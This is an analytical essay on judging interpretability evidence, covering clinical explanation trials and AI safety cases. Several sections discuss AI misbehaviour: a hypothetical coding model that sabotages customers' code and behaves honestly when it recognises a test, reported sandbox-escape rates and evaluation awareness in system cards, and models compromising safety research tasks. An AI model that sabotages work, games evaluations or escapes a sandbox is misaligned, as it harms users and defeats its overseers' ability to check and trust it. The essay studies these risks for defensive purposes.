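The hospital's calculation that explanations must expose 95% of dangerous errors assumed that somebody would correct every error they exposed. The model wrongly clears 200 patients a year, so the explanations would expose 190 of these errors and miss 10. The hospital counted on radiologists to catch half of those 10, which would keep the number of patients sent home untreated within its limit of 5. If doctors overlooked half of the 190 warnings, or trusted the model despite them, up to 95 more patients could go home untreated.

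A faithful explanation can still be inadequate. It may be irrelevant to the decision or arrive too late to inform it. A doctor may misread it, or it may reveal a fault that nobody knows how to repair. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that recommends a change of dose and lists scores of +0.12 for age, −0.08 for blood pressure and +0.15 for kidney function. These scores may describe the model accurately, but a nurse needs to know why the change makes clinical sense for this patient.

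### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into levels by who takes part and how close the task is to the real one. The examples and claims in the table apply these levels to the pneumonia model.

| Level | Example | What a safety argument can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded: real users, real task | Radiologists diagnose patients with and without heat maps | These users make fewer errors on this task with the heat maps |
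| Human-grounded: people, simplified task | Volunteers see a scan and its heat map and predict the model's output | People can understand heat maps of this kind |
| Functionally grounded: no people, proxy measure | Software counts the regions that each heat map highlights | The heat maps have a property that earlier trials linked to better decisions |

The claim in the last row needs those earlier trials. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them, though they also accept proxies when a method is immature or human experiments would be unethical. A fidelity score also involves no people, so it can support a claim about the model but not about what doctors will do with the explanation.

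In simplified tasks, asking volunteers to choose the better of two explanations measures plausibility, while asking them to predict the model's output, or to say what would have to change to alter it, measures understanding. For trials of the real task, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the explanation's benefit with that of an explanation from another person, which is a demanding baseline.

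Some researchers have tried using AI models in place of human participants. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) did this for two tasks about reliance. On one of them, the models did so well without help that explanations could improve their results only slightly, which made the models a poor match for the original human participants. Developers could use such models to discard bad designs early, but a safety argument about doctors still needs evidence from studies with doctors.

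### Clinicians with a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., JAMA, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

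Each participant first assessed two patients without AI, then six with a model's predictions. The model was a standard one for three of those six patients and a deliberately biased one for the other three. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see only the predictions. The table shows the change from the baseline accuracy of 73.0%.

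| Source of the predictions | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, participants who saw heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The heat maps may have made no difference, and even a 7.2-point benefit would leave more than a third of the harm from the biased model. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) quotes only the 9.1-point fall in accuracy among participants who saw explanations, which could suggest that the explanations caused it, but accuracy fell further without them.

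The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heat maps explicitly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But a clinician who sees highlighted bones still has to work out that the model is using age and then decide to ignore its prediction. A busy radiologist at the hospital could likewise see the ward's mark highlighted and still rely on the prediction.

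The participants were clinicians, but they assessed written cases and could not order another test or ask a colleague, so the trial doesn't show exactly how much harm a biased model would do on a ward. It is still strong evidence against assuming, in a safety case, that clinicians will notice a model is biased because they can see its heat maps.

### Trials in which explanations helped

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports a newer randomised trial with a better result. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues recruited 101 radiologists, who made 2,020 assessments of cases with text and images. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, supplied a diagnosis alone, a list of the five most likely diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy with the reasoning was 7.2% higher than with the diagnosis alone and 9.7% higher than with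 the list. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a trade press report, the list increased the risk of following a wrong suggestion, even though it is a familiar format for doctors.

The result probably differs from that of the heat map trial partly because radiologists can check written reasoning. If a step mentions fluid around the lungs, they can look for the fluid. A heat map shows where to look but makes no medical claim to check. Radiologists can catch a false statement about the image whether or not the steps are GPT-4's real reasoning, so the benefit doesn't depend on that. The trial is therefore good evidence that the explanations are useful, but it provides no evidence that they are faithful to the model.

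Written explanations don't always help, however. In August 2026, *Nature Medicine* published experiments by Xu and colleagues in which 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions with AI. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that the physicians did best when they saw only the model's prediction. DHInsights, a health technology outlet, reports that when the AI was right, a language model's explanations improved the lay participants' accuracy by 13.4%, more than the prediction alone did. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with the explanations and by 14.6% with the prediction alone.

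Expertise probably accounts for part of the variation, since users can check an explanation only if they know enough about the subject. But *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites work by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. Experts may already notice most of what an explanation could show them.

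Reviews of the field also report mixed results. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (2025) found 13 studies of the effect of explanations on performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reports better diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies. But most of those studies compared performance before and after clinicians received help, so the improvement may have come from the prediction rather than the explanation.

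Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, measured the effect of explanations separately from the effect of predictions. Ten sonographers estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's predictions, and then with explanations as well. The predictions cut the average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. The explanations reduced it a little further, but not significantly, and some sonographers did worse with them. Comparing only the first and last stages would have made the whole improvement look like an effect of explainable AI.

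### Over-reliance

People over-rely on an AI system when they accept its wrong advice. To detect this, a trial has to report separately how often people accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Rejection of wrong advice was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants made better decisions overall because they accepted more advice, and there was no sign that they had become better at telling good advice from bad.

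A supporting citation can make people much more likely to accept wrong advice as well as correct advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model's advice came with a supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without one. But physicians who had been right resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time when it came with a citation, compared with 92% without one.

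Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often each situation arises. The change in the share of correct decisions is

$$\Delta=x\,(a_1-a_0)-y\,(r_0-r_1)$$

Here $x$ is the share of decisions on which the person would be wrong and the advice is right, and $y$ is the share on which the person would be right and the advice is wrong. The person adopts correct advice at rate $a_0$ without the explanation and $a_1$ with it, and resists wrong advice at rate $r_0$ without the explanation and $r_1$ with it. On all other decisions, the person and the advice are both right or both wrong, so following the advice makes no difference.

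With the physicians' figures, $\Delta=0.43x-0.57y$, so citations help only if $x$ is at least a third larger than $y$. If $x$ is 20% and $y$ is 5%, accuracy rises by about 6 percentage points. This calculation attributes the whole difference to the citations, which probably overstates both their benefit and their harm. The physicians themselves judged whether a citation supported the advice, so they may have judged citations more favourably when they already found the advice convincing.

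Users' trust is a poor substitute for these measurements. Lakkaraju and Bastani's misleading explanations led domain experts to trust a problematic model, and participants in the experiments by Xu and colleagues often found vague or generic reasons more convincing. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), a model's predictions raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations raised their trust and confidence but did not significantly change their accuracy. Users' acceptance of advice is also a poor substitute, because greater acceptance helps only if the advice is right. *Comparison of shap and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) found that 63 clinicians accepted advice more readily with a clinical explanation than with feature scores or no explanation.

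Developers can reduce over-reliance by changing when the explanation appears. Xu and colleagues found that people relied more on the AI when they saw explanations before making their own assessment, so an interface could require a provisional diagnosis first. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites evidence that designs that force people to think in this way reduce over-reliance but make the system less pleasant or convenient to use. It also cites a study in which training clinicians about AI did not eliminate over-reliance.

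### Separate criteria for medical imaging

In *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), four researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration propose a framework for assessing explanations in medical imaging devices. It has four criteria:

- Consistency: the explanation changes little when the image changes slightly.
- Plausibility: the explanation agrees with what experts have marked as relevant.
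- Fidelity: the explanation matches the model's internal mechanisms.
- Usefulness: the explanation helps clinicians do the task better or faster.

Lago and colleagues tested two heat map methods, Eigen CAM and Ablation CAM, on the first three criteria. They used 150 synthetic mammograms, half with a lesion in a known place. Changing the radiation dose or rotating the image noticeably altered the heat maps, though the detector's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation CAM did better on plausibility and fidelity. They did not test usefulness, which requires a study with medical professionals. They also set no pass marks, leaving developers to justify their own for each application.

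Keeping the criteria separate is sensible, but the proposed order is risky. To save clinicians' time, an explanation must pass tests of consistency, plausibility and fidelity, in that order, before they evaluate it. If the pneumonia model relies on the ward's mark, a faithful heat map would highlight the mark, differ from the radiologists' annotations and fail the plausibility test. The hospital might then discard the method that had exposed the fault. Lago and colleagues give a similar example, in which a heat map scores badly on plausibility because it correctly shows a flawed classifier using background information. It would be safer to test fidelity before plausibility, and to treat an implausible but faithful explanation as a warning about the model.

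### Engineers and auditors as users

Clinicians want to know whether to rely on a prediction, engineers want to find and repair a fault, and auditors want to know whether a serious fault exists. Like clinicians, engineers and auditors can misread or ignore explanations. The AI agent in AuditBench received a good clue from a sparse autoencoder but kept asking generic questions, which was much the same mistake as that of the clinicians who saw highlighted bones.

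A developer can test a tool for engineers the same way as a tool for doctors. Half of the engineers, chosen at random, get the tool, and the other half get the best simple alternative, such as a chat window and time to write prompts. The developer then counts the planted faults each group finds, its false alarms, and the faults it repairs.

Simple alternatives to interpretability tools have often done well. In AuditBench, the best tools needed no access to the model's internal components, and Karvonen and colleagues found that activation-reading tools gave no benefit beyond a transcript. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites benchmark results in which prompting and further training outperformed methods based on sparse autoencoders at changing a model's behaviour. Interpretability tools may still be useful for finding faults that prompts can't reveal, but the developer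 has to demonstrate that advantage on such faults.

### Detecting an error and correcting it

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether engineers can use information inside a model to correct its mistakes. The task was medical triage of 400 patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard that required action. Qwen 2.5 7B, an open language model, detected 65 of these hazards (45.1%). A probe trained on its activations distinguished hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. The paper subtracts 45.1% from 98.2% and reports a gap of 53 percentage points between the information in the model's activations and its output.

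The subtraction mixes two measures. The 45.1% is the share of hazards that the model caught, while AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks the cases. The probe's reported accuracy allows a fairer comparison. It classified 96.25% of the cases correctly, so it made 15 errors. Even if all 15 were missed hazards, it still caught 129 of the 144 hazards, or about 90%.

The model's own score was also too low, because the software that read its answers looked for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider. With a better list of phrases, the model caught 72.9% of the hazards. On this basis, the gap in hazards caught is between 17 and 27 points. (Basu and colleagues' own corrected figure, which still subtracts the share of hazards caught from AUROC, is 25.)

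It's also doubtful that the probe measures knowledge of medical hazards. One physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases came from real patient messages. A probe that detected only where a case came from would have an AUROC of about 83%. The probe on the model's first layer reached 96%, which suggests that vocabulary and style account for much of the result.

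The attempts at correction don't depend on that figure. Basu and colleagues changed the activations in several ways and counted how many missed hazards the model then caught and how many previously caught hazards it then missed. They ran the first two tests on Steerling-8B, a language model designed to use named concepts, and the others on Qwen.

| Change to the activations | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
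|---|---|---|
| Concepts associated with hazards | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, high strength | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Direction separating caught from missed hazards, highest strength | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Even the best method left 76% of the errors uncorrected. That result may be optimistic because the researchers calculated the direction from the same hazards they then tried to correct. They also ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at the same strength. The zeros for the sparse autoencoder are weak evidence against such tools in general, because Basu and colleagues trained it on only 400 cases and it was barely sparse, with an average of 1,455 active features per token.

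Konrad and colleagues describe the 53 points as a gap between internal representations and "output correction", but that figure includes no corrected outputs. The low correction rate is better evidence for their point. A developer can't claim that a model is safe because engineers can predict its errors unless someone can also prevent or correct them.

Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that flags cases for a person to review, which doesn't require changing the model's activations. A nurse who receives an alert can phone the patient even if no one knows how to correct the model's answer. The hospital would first need to test the probe on only real messages and check that the number of alerts is manageable.

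### Whether usefulness can replace faithfulness

If doctors in a trial make fewer errors with an explanation, a hospital may see no reason to ask whether the explanation is faithful. This view has much in its favour, because the aim is to protect patients and a well-run trial measures that more directly than any fidelity score. Konrad and colleagues make a related argument about deployment in general, noting that hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how surgeons think and rely on examinations, supervision, monitoring and the power to withdraw a licence. They propose similar conditions for AI, including a defined area of use, monitoring after release and a procedure for withdrawing approval.

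The pragmatic view works best when the trial closely matches the intended use, with the same model, similar users and patients, and a similar rate of wrong advice. It also helps if doctors soon find out whether a diagnosis was right, so that the hospital would notice if the benefit disappeared.

The trial should include a control for explanations that help for reasons other than their content. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes such a control, in which researchers shuffled the features and scores in a dosing model's explanations and gave the faulty versions to clinicians without telling them. If clinicians benefit as much from shuffled explanations as from real ones, the content of the explanations isn't what helps them.

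The view fails when conditions change. Suppose the hospital ran its trial when $x$ was 20% and $y$ was 5%, and found that explanations with the same effects as the citations raised accuracy by about 6 points. It then buys a new scanner, and the model makes many more errors, as the retinal system did. If $x$ falls to 10% and $y$ rises to 20%, the same explanations lower accuracy by about 7 points. They are as persuasive as before, but when the doctor and the model disagree, the model is now usually wrong.

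Jacovi and Goldberg's invented system, which coloured nouns when the model was right and punctuation when it was wrong, could fail just as suddenly. The colouring helps users only while it tracks the model's accuracy, and they couldn't tell from the coloured words if it stopped doing so. A faithful explanation can help engineers predict problems before conditions change. If they know that the model relies on image brightness, they can expect trouble with a scanner that produces darker images. But the trial with biased predictions showed that they can't assume doctors will notice the trouble.

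The users can change as well. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites evidence that endoscopists became worse at detecting abnormalities without AI after using it routinely. If radiologists lose skill in the same way, they will catch fewer of the model's errors than they did in the trial, even if the model, the scanner and the patients stay the same. A hospital that relies only on the explanation's proven usefulness therefore has to limit its claim to the conditions of the trial and decide in advance which changes, including the passage of time, require a new trial.

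## How the evidence is combined and judged in a safety case

A developer who has tested an explanation in several ways must still judge how much confidence the combined results justify. Every kind of test has a weakness, and a second test helps only to the extent that it catches errors the first one misses.

### A worked argument

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that writes code for other companies. The danger is sabotage, meaning that the model deliberately plants security flaws in the code. The customers' programmers will review the code but won't catch every flaw.

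The developer checks for sabotage with a probe. Its researchers trained copies of the model to sabotage code in certain situations, recorded the copies' activations as they wrote code with and without sabotage, and trained the probe to tell the two apart. They then gave the release model 3,000 coding tasks, and the probe flagged none of them.

The developer can now truthfully say that it found no sign of sabotage. But the check is meant to help decide on the release, and for that the developer needs to claim that the model is unlikely to sabotage customers' code. To get from the first claim to the second, it must also claim that the probe would probably have raised an alarm if the model were inclined to sabotage code. Most of the evidence has to support this claim about the probe, which belongs under the faithfulness of the method in Ward and Habli's pattern.

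| Kind of test | Evidence the developer needs | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs | The saboteur copies set off the probe on tasks that trigger their sabotage, but not on nearly identical tasks that don't | The probe may have learned to recognise the trigger, not the sabotage |
| Internal interventions | Erasing the probe's direction makes the copies sabotage less, while erasing a random direction doesn't | The release model could sabotage code through a different mechanism |
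| Replacement model | An attribution graph traces one copy's sabotage back to the activations that the probe reads | The error nodes may hide the step that matters |
| Planted behaviour | In a blind test, the probe finds most saboteurs, including some trained by methods that played no part in building it | Sabotage that nobody planted may leave fainter traces |
| Negative controls | The probe rarely raises an alarm on copies given the same amount of harmless training | A low false alarm rate is no evidence about misses |
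| Written explanations | A monitor that reads the model's reasoning on the same tasks finds no plan to sabotage | The model can leave its reasons out of the text |
| Statistics | The tasks are numerous and independent enough to limit the alarm rate | The limit applies to tasks like these, and customers' code may differ |
| Trial with users | Engineers who receive an alarm investigate it correctly and can delay the release | They may act differently when a delay would cost the company money |

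Good results in every row still leave much unproven. If 3,000 tasks raise no alarm, the alarm rate is at most about one in 1,000 at 95% confidence, but a model that sabotages one task in 100,000 would almost certainly pass the same test. If customers then gave it a million tasks a day, it would plant about ten flaws a day.

A worse problem is that the model may recognise the tasks as a test and write honest code. The probe's negative result would then be correct, because the model never formed the intention to sabotage that the probe is meant to detect. People often recommend internal checks because a model can behave well when it is being tested, but an internal check that uses the same test tasks can fail for the same reason as a behavioural test.

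### Tests with a shared blind spot

Suppose a developer initially sees a 10% chance that its model is a saboteur. The developer has two tests, each of which detects 80% of saboteurs and never raises a false alarm. If the tests miss saboteurs independently, 4% of saboteurs (20% of 20%) will get past both.

Now suppose that 10% of saboteurs recognise any test built from these coding tasks, so both tests miss them. Each test misses one in nine of the other saboteurs, which keeps its overall miss rate at 20%. The share of saboteurs that $n$ such tests all miss is

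$$m_n=c+(1-c)\,q^n$$

where $c$ is the shared blind spot, here 0.1, and $q$ is the miss rate outside it, here 1/9. The table shows how likely it is that the model is a saboteur if every test comes back clean.

| Tests | Saboteurs that every test misses | Probability after clean results |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 2.2% |
| Two, independent | 4% | 0.4% |
| Two, with the shared blind spot | 11.1% | 1.2% |
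| Ten, with the shared blind spot | 10.0% | 1.1% |
| One, plus an independent test that detects only 50% | 10% | 1.1% |

With the shared blind spot, the probability can't fall below 1.1%, no matter how many tests the developer adds. A mediocre test that fails for different reasons adds slightly more evidence than a second good test that fails for the same reason as the first.

Tests can miss the same failures because they use the same tasks, read the same activations or rely on the same planted saboteurs. Adding a sparse autoencoder to the probe would therefore strengthen the evidence less than the autoencoder's own detection rate suggests. A security firm's review of code that the model wrote during the developer's ordinary work would probably add more, because that work would give the model fewer signs that it was being tested.

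Developers can look for shared blind spots by running both tests on the same planted saboteurs. If each test misses 10 out of 50, independent tests should share about 2 misses, while tests with the blind spot described above would share 5 or 6. This comparison reveals only the blind spots that the planted saboteurs can trigger. If none of them detects when it is being tested, the two tests will look more independent than they are.

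### Simplifications that are true enough

The worked argument treats planted saboteurs as if they were natural ones and test tasks as if they were customers' tasks. Neither assumption is strictly true, but a safety case can't avoid some assumptions like these. In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that developers should look for the simplifications in a safety case and show that each one is "true enough" for the decision. They took the idea from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who calls such simplifications felicitous falsehoods. For example, a road map with every road drawn far too wide is true enough for planning a journey but not for deciding whether a lorry will fit down a lane.

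Applied to the coding model, the list might begin like this:

| Simplification | True enough if |
|---|---|
| Planted saboteurs stand in for natural ones | The probe also finds saboteurs trained in ways very different from those used to build it |
| Sabotage lies along one direction in the activations | Saboteurs found by other means also set off the probe |
| The test tasks stand in for customers' tasks | The model can't tell the two apart, or acts the same when it can |
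| The tested version stands in for the released one | The developer repeats the main tests on the final version |

The first simplification needs a great deal of support for a release in which the model updates software automatically, but may not need much for a small trial in which programmers check every line.

The list of simplifications is one part of what Barrett and colleagues call an Understanding Basis. The other parts show that the argument is coherent, rests on evidence, and either agrees with outside knowledge or explains why it doesn't. Barrett and colleagues worry that safety cases written in a hurry, or with the help of AI, may read well although nobody understands them. The person who approves the release therefore also writes a statement that their understanding is sufficient. They have to support it by explaining the case, reasoning from it, using it to make predictions,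 challenging it and revising it. They also have to say what they don't understand and whether that matters.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, and on the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They report that the most valuable additions to current practice were looking for simplifications and looking for disagreement with outside sources, and that the analysis changed the design of the system as well as the argument. They have not yet checked whether their tests of a decision-maker's understanding work. The method also can't reveal a simplification that nobody notices, so it would help if outsiders drew up their own list. Customers are poorly placed to do this because, as Barrett and colleagues note, frontier developers do not currently give them a safety case for the underlying model.

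### How the ratings of 2024 have aged

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sorted the arguments a developer might use into four categories in *Safety Cases*. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, and in a control argument, that safeguards would stop it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model would behave well even though it could cause harm. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgement of another AI system that it has reason to trust.

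Clymer and colleagues rated 16 example arguments on practicality (whether developers could make the argument soon), maximum strength (how much confidence it could give) and scalability (whether it would work for very powerful systems). Interpretability appears in two of them, one about control and one about trustworthiness. Neither ranked among the top three overall, which were monitoring, reasoning that the model writes out, and testbeds. No argument got full marks on all three scales. Clymer and colleagues also expected that developers would probably need fundamental research advances to show that a model isn't merely pretending to be safe, or to find out what it believes about its own actions. Interpretability would be most useful for these two purposes.

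Interpretability has become much more practical since 2024. Anthropic now uses it in audits before a release, which was then mostly a research ambition. Its strength has not improved as much. In AuditBench, tools that read activations found planted behaviours only slightly more often than plain conversation did, and sometimes less often. Its scalability to the newest models is still largely untested, because the published controls mostly use far weaker ones.

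One of the higher-ranked arguments also looks weaker now, because the hint experiments made written reasoning look less reliable than it may have seemed in 2024. AuditBench is an improvement on earlier testbeds. Interpretability may therefore compare better with the other arguments than it did before, although its own evidence is still weak.

Clymer and colleagues also recommend that reviewers read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that safety authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. That history matters less than the need for someone other than the developer to look for a blind spot that all the developer's tests share, because the developer has little incentive to look for it.

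### What Anthropic reported in 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. According to the third claim, severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is very unlikely. Anthropic gives four supports for it:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
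- Experience with adversarially designed training suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- It is somewhat unlikely that the training of these particular models produced it.
- The alignment assessment of the models makes it unlikely.

The conclusion, "very unlikely", is stronger than any single piece of evidence for it. That is reasonable if the pieces of evidence would fail for different reasons, but the first and last may fail for the same reason. If Anthropic's assessments can't detect a certain kind of misalignment, they would have missed it in the earlier models as well as the new ones. The earlier models' record in everyday use depends less on those assessments, so it is more independent evidence, at least for misalignment that would have become apparent by now.

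Interpretability is only one contributor to this judgement. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists it with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing. Anthropic also argues in the *Risk Report* that safeguards would limit the harm from misalignment, but it is less confident about unknown, pervasive misalignment, for which it calls mitigation of catastrophic harm only "somewhat likely". Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review the assessment. Such a review may find mistakes in the reasoning, but it is not evidence that Claude is trustworthy, because a misaligned Claude might write the same review.

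Later releases reused this argument. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of greater uncertainty after Anthropic disclosed incidents in which its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. The models' behaviour therefore led to the change, and the card's summary does not attribute any of it to an internal check. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating and referred readers to the August report.

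Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026), describes the more visible role of interpretability in the models' system card. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10 for various internal states. For evaluation awareness, a score of 6 or more means the tools' readouts connect the model's sense of being tested to a specific choice it made.

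| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures affect how to interpret another result from the same release. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic tested the models on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine the model. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The new model may be better behaved, or it may be better at recognising tests. Anthropic says that the models' increased suspicion of being tested makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

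cheema makes two criticisms. Confusing wording and incomplete results leave it unclear how common evaluation awareness is, and Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how it changes the model's behaviour, in size or even direction. The second criticism is the more serious one for a safety case. A model that suspects a test and becomes slightly more careful is very different from one that would have broken the rules if it had felt unobserved, and both could score 6.

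The score also depends on how a judge model interprets readouts, and an interpretation is weaker evidence than an intervention. Researchers could intervene by suppressing the internal signal for "this is a test" and running the same sandbox scenarios again. If the escape rate stayed near 3%, the improvement would look genuine. To validate the pipeline, they could tell the model about the test in half of the transcripts, hide those passages from the judge and check whether the scores still differ between the two halves. Comparing the results with those of a second judge that reads only the text would show how much the interpretability tools add.

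### What outside reviewers said

The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security. The blogger thezvi points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR had an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Using a stronger version is a cautious way to test what a model can do, but not necessarily what it tends to do, because further training can change its behaviour in either direction.

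thezvi tentatively agrees that the risk of misalignment is low but has doubts about how Anthropic updates the argument. For the new model, Anthropic lists only what has changed since the last report. Stronger covert capabilities weakened the first claim, that models are unlikely to be able to do much harm unnoticed, and also weakened the parts of the third and fourth claims that depend on it. Anthropic considers the conclusions safe because they had more support than they needed. thezvi fears that this format will keep an argument alive too long, since each small change is easy to dismiss.

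Small changes between models add up. If each new model made an audit 10% more likely to miss a dangerous behaviour, a miss rate of 20% would grow to about 52% after ten releases. Anthropic relies on redundant lines of evidence, but they are redundant only if they don't all miss the same problem. A model that recognises tests can weaken several of them at once.

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* examined the documentation for an earlier release and didn't test the models. Its reviewers found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depend on internal tools, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. British government testers found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research tasks, and the reviewers criticised the card for reporting this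 inconspicuously under a reassuring headline. They found similar limitations in system cards from OpenAI and Google, and judged that Anthropic discloses more than either company on some points.

Internal evidence is especially hard for outsiders to check because they need access to a model's activations to repeat the tests, whereas they can repeat a test of its answers just by querying it.

### Three checklists from 2026

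Several groups have proposed standards for judging such evidence. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The coding model's developer would have to say in advance what result would refute the claim that the probe detects sabotage. The developer would then show that the probe still works on other programming languages and repeated runs, and use it to predict which new tasks will lead a saboteur copy to plant a flaw.

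One example shows why reproducibility has to extend to unfamiliar data. A translation model has a neuron that is active when it chooses a masculine word in Spanish. In the training data, every doctor is male and every man is a doctor, so the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male". If it represents "doctor", the model is choosing the gender based on the profession, which is a bias. If it represents "male", the neuron is not evidence of bias. Repeating the test on similar sentences would keep giving the same result under either reading. We could only tell which is right by testing a sentence about a female doctor or a man with another job.

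Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, are more concerned with how researchers document their work. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right but had used methods whose results could not be compared. Lan and colleagues want every claim linked to the experiments and assumptions it depends on, and a public platform where others can add failed replications and criticisms at any time. Their provisional guidelines ask researchers to test explanations on changed inputs, report unfavourable cases, run the method on random models and use interventions to confirm correlations.

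This would have helped a developer who relied on the circuit for completing sentences about Mary and John. The criticisms of that work appeared in separate papers over several years, so someone who read only the original would have missed them. But Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and that nobody should trust an auditing system before it has been tried in practice.

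Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for assessing claims about a model's mechanisms on five dimensions and combining the results in one protocol. This should make it easier to compare methods and notice when a claim is well supported on one dimension but barely tested on another. They also discuss how interpretability can make a system less safe, for example when a partial explanation creates false confidence, when a method fails after release, or when an attacker exploits what researchers have learned.

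The three proposals overlap, but a developer could reasonably apply Lee, Liu and colleagues' standards while formulating a claim, the five dimensions while planning the tests, and Lan and colleagues' record after publication. A claim could satisfy all three and still be too narrow, because whether a simplification is true enough depends on the decision it informs. The claim "This probe detects sabotage in Python programs by planted saboteurs" might be falsifiable, reproducible, predictive and fully documented, but a customer could still learn little from it about a natural saboteur.

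### How much weight internal evidence should carry

Some researchers argue that safety cases for advanced models need evidence from inside the model. Their best argument is that behavioural tests show only how a model acts when tested. Konrad and colleagues cite a benchmark on which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, distinguished test conversations from real ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. They also cite work showing that developers can train or prompt models to do badly on selected tests of dangerous capabilities. If a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, more tests of the same kind will only produce more good behaviour, but its activations might still reveal that it suspects a test.

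Others accept this but doubt that internal evidence alone will be reliable enough to judge a system safe, given the published detection rates for planted behaviours. Lee, Liu and colleagues add that interventions on features often affect several behaviours at once, work on some inputs but not on similar ones, and fail to distinguish between several possible causes. In one case they cite, a refusal feature found in chat conversations did not carry over to ordinary web text.

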